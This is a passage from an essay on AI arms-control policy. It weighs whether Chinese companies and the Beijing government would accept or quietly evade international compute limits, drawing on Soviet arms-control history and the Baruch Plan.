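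The Chinese government has strong powers to overrule private firms. In November 2020, regulators stopped the huge share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon in court and still go public, but a Chinese company in open conflict with Beijing would be in a much weaker position. Chinese firms therefore seem unlikely to openly resist a limit that Xi Jinping had signed. Similarly, Oleg Baklanov could not stop START once Gorbachev wanted it.

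Quieter resistance is easier to imagine. Soviet defense managers carried out *konversiya*, the conversion of military industry to civilian production, while preserving as much military capacity as they could. Chinese developers, like American ones, might comply with the wording of a computing cap while improving their algorithms. A secret state laboratory would resemble the Soviet ministries more than any of these companies does, and would be much harder for outsiders to inspect.

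The Chinese government's view of the terms may matter more than that of companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to research by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz describes. They conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Beijing could see a limit that way if it were set while the United States is ahead.
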